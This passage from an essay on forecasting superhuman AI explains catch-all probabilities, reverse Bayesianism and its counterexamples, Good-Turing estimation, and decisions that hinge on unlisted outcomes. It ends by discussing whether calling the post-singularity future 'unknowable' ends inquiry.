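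Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 1998 exchange, proposed a more systematic way to find scenarios. He suggested listing the questions on which existing scenarios differ, making a grid with one axis per question, and looking for empty cells. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells, which is too many to plan for but may include some that nobody has considered. The grid still can't cover questions that nobody has asked. Vinge admitted in 2005 that his own method "does not cover the space of all surprises".

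### Probabilities for unlisted possibilities

Forecasters can allow for such surprises by reserving some probability for possibilities that nobody has listed. This reserved share is called the catch-all.

Suppose a planner has thought of only the first three of Vinge's scenarios. She gives a probability of 0.5 to growth levelling off, 0.3 to growth that leads to superhuman machines, and 0.1 to a collapse of computing. The remaining 0.1 is her catch-all. She then hears about the fourth scenario, which for simplicity we treat as excluding the others, and gives it 0.04. If she takes this from the catch-all, the catch-all falls to 0.06 and her other probabilities stay the same.

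The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule for such cases in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning tells people how to change their probabilities when they learn that something they had considered is true. Reverse Bayesianism covers the discovery of a possibility they had never considered. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, their ratio should stay the same:

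P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ is the probability after it. The planner follows this rule, since the ratio of 0.5 to 0.3 is still 5 to 3. Someone who never kept a catch-all and began with 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111 also follows it by multiplying each number by 0.96 to make room for the new scenario, which gives 0.533, 0.320 and 0.107. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new scenario should get, so the 0.04 must be chosen on other grounds.

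The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule isn't always right, because a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests something you had not thought of, that the two might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship.

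The same can happen to the planner. She may realize that governments would be most tempted to take control of computers when superhuman machines seemed close. Some of the futures she had expected to end in superhuman machines would then end in government control instead. The last column of the table shows one reasonable response.

| | Before | Old ratios kept | Old ratios changed |
|---|---|---|---|
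| Growth levels off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Superhuman machines | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Computing collapses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Government control | not listed | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Catch-all | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The ratio of the first two has gone from 5:3 to 2:1, which breaks the rule without any obvious mistake in her reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson think the rule still works when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) responds to other counterexamples by dividing the process into two stages. People first work out how their set of possibilities has changed, then extend their probabilities to it.

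This matters for forecasts about superhuman machines because many new ideas about them will change how likely the old scenarios seem. A forecaster who always takes a new idea's probability from the catch-all and leaves the other probabilities alone will miss some of these changes.

A catch-all may also not make sense at all, because to understand "everything else", a person seems to need some idea of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. Steele and Stefánsson therefore prefer a more modest version, which covers the possibilities the person suspects she has left out. That seems good enough for planning. A family can save for unexpected repairs without having a concept of every possible repair.

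Choosing the size of the catch-all is harder. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later wrote about the intelligence explosion, published a method for a similar problem, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies in a forest, and 12 species appear only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 12 in 100.

The method works because the naturalist can keep sampling from the same forest, but forecasters have no past transitions to superhuman intelligence to sample. They can check how often earlier lists of scenarios left out what happened. But humans were running the world then, so forecasters who rely on that record will probably set the probability of the catch-all, the outcomes missing from their list, too low.

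### When the catch-all decides

A decision depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be and how likely they are. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use solar geoengineering as an example. Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but nobody has tried this on the scale needed, and its side effects are mostly unknown.

Suppose that a government values each outcome compared with not spraying. It gives a probability of 0.5 to great success, worth 10, and 0.3 to modest success, worth 4. It gives 0.1 to severe smog, worth −20, and keeps 0.1 for outcomes it hasn't thought of, with an average value of v. The expected value of spraying is:

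0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.1 × v = 4.2 + 0.1v

Spraying is worthwhile if v is above −42. A minister who sets v at −10 gets a total of 3.2 and votes to spray, while a colleague who sets it at −100 gets −5.8 and votes against. They disagree only about the value of outcomes that neither of them can describe.

Steele and Stefánsson point out that such choices can reveal something about people's attitudes. If the listed outcomes alone would lead the second minister to spray, but she refuses, we can infer that she expects the unlisted ones to be bad. This explains her vote, but neither minister can work out from it what number to use.

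The problem is smaller when surprises would be about equally good or bad whatever people choose, because the catch-all then adds the same amount to the value of every option and doesn't affect the comparison. This is roughly true of choosing between two ordinary hospitals, but not of choosing whether to build a superhuman machine, since many of the possible surprises would come from the machine.

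When people can't estimate v, they can sometimes limit how low it could go. A small trial might reveal some of the surprises with limited losses, and being able to stop a project gives people a chance to act on what they find. Vinge hoped that scenario planning would provide the same kind of flexibility. But these safeguards are least reliable in the most important case, because people might not be able to stop a superhuman machine with bad aims.

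### Whether the claim ends inquiry

In the 1990s several people who took superhuman intelligence seriously complained that the word "unknowable" did practical harm. Anders Sandberg, who writes about future technology, observed that many discussions ended when somebody announced that we can't predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an argument by calling something the will of God. He also thought it made people feel helpless, as if the singularity were destiny. Hanson and Bostrom shared his complaint, and Bostrom added that the claim removes any reason to steer toward a better future.

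These are good reasons to dislike the claim, but they don't show that it is false. A doctor who says nobody knows what causes an illness may discourage the patient and still be right. If the future were completely unforeseeable, people would have no reason to try to steer it, even if they wanted one.

Still, nobody has shown that the strong claim is true, and wrongly accepting it could do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. People who ignore a partly foreseeable future may fail to prevent an avoidable disaster. If the future is unforeseeable, studying it wastes some effort and may make people overconfident, leading them to act on bad forecasts. It seems better to risk this second mistake, provided that forecasters admit how little they know.

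Some people who consider the future unimaginable have also tried to describe it. Vinge kept writing scenarios, and Kokotajlo's group published a detailed attempt after calling the task impossible.

Bostrom's conclusion also follows only from the strongest version of the claim. People can have a reason to try to influence the future without being able to describe the world that will result. For example, someone who believes only that careful testing makes a disaster slightly less likely has a reason to test a machine carefully.
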